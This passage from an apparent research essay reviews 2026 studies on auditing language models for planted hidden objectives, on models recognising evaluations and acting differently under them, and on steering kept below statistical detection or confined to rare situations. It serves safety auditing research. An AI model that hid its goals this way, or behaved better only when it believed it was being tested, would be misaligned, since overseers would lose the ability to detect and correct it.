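Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. They added each behaviour through narrow extra training, which can leave clear traces in a small part of the model. An objective that develops gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely through the model.

An audit may also fail because the model hardly has the behaviour the auditor is looking for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. It required each model to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Only seven passed, and the paper's auditing method worked on all of them. If an auditor had failed on one of the other six, this might have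 been the reason.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a planted behaviour should appear reliably and leave the model's general abilities intact. It also measures whether the model's reasoning and internal activity still look natural. According to its survey of earlier work, Marks and colleagues reported how often their model showed the target behaviour but none of the other measures. The success of their auditing teams is therefore good evidence that audits can find a planted objective, but weaker evidence that they can find one nobody planted.

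### Recognised tests and rare goals

A capable forecaster might behave well because it recognises a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) write in *EvalDetectBench* that leading language models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that in roughly 9% of transcripts from one evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 said it might be in a test, and a model can also recognise a test without saying so.

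Models do not always behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings. But when Betley and colleagues told models that the donation question was part of an evaluation, the bias fell on average. A test that models recognise may therefore underestimate steering.

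The pattern test avoids part of this problem because an auditor can apply it to forecasts the newspaper published before anyone planned an audit. A forecaster that expected audits could still limit how often it steered. If it got the result it wanted in 13 of 20 evenly balanced cases, that would be three more than expected by chance, but a fair coin does at least that well 13% of the time. At the same rate over 200 cases, the excess would be more than four standard errors.

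Goals that appear only in rare situations are harder to detect. If a forecaster steers in one situation in 1,000, an auditor who tests 300 random situations has a 74% chance of including none where it steers, and would need to test about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one. Tests that Anthropic's agents designed for particular behaviours had a similar weakness. They distinguished models with a planted behaviour from those without it in 88% of attempts, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

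None of these studies tested whether a deployed forecaster selects among stable points. The forecasts that Betley and colleagues collected had no effect on the events they described, Krueger and colleagues' recommenders affected only simulated users, and the AuditBench models were not forecasters.
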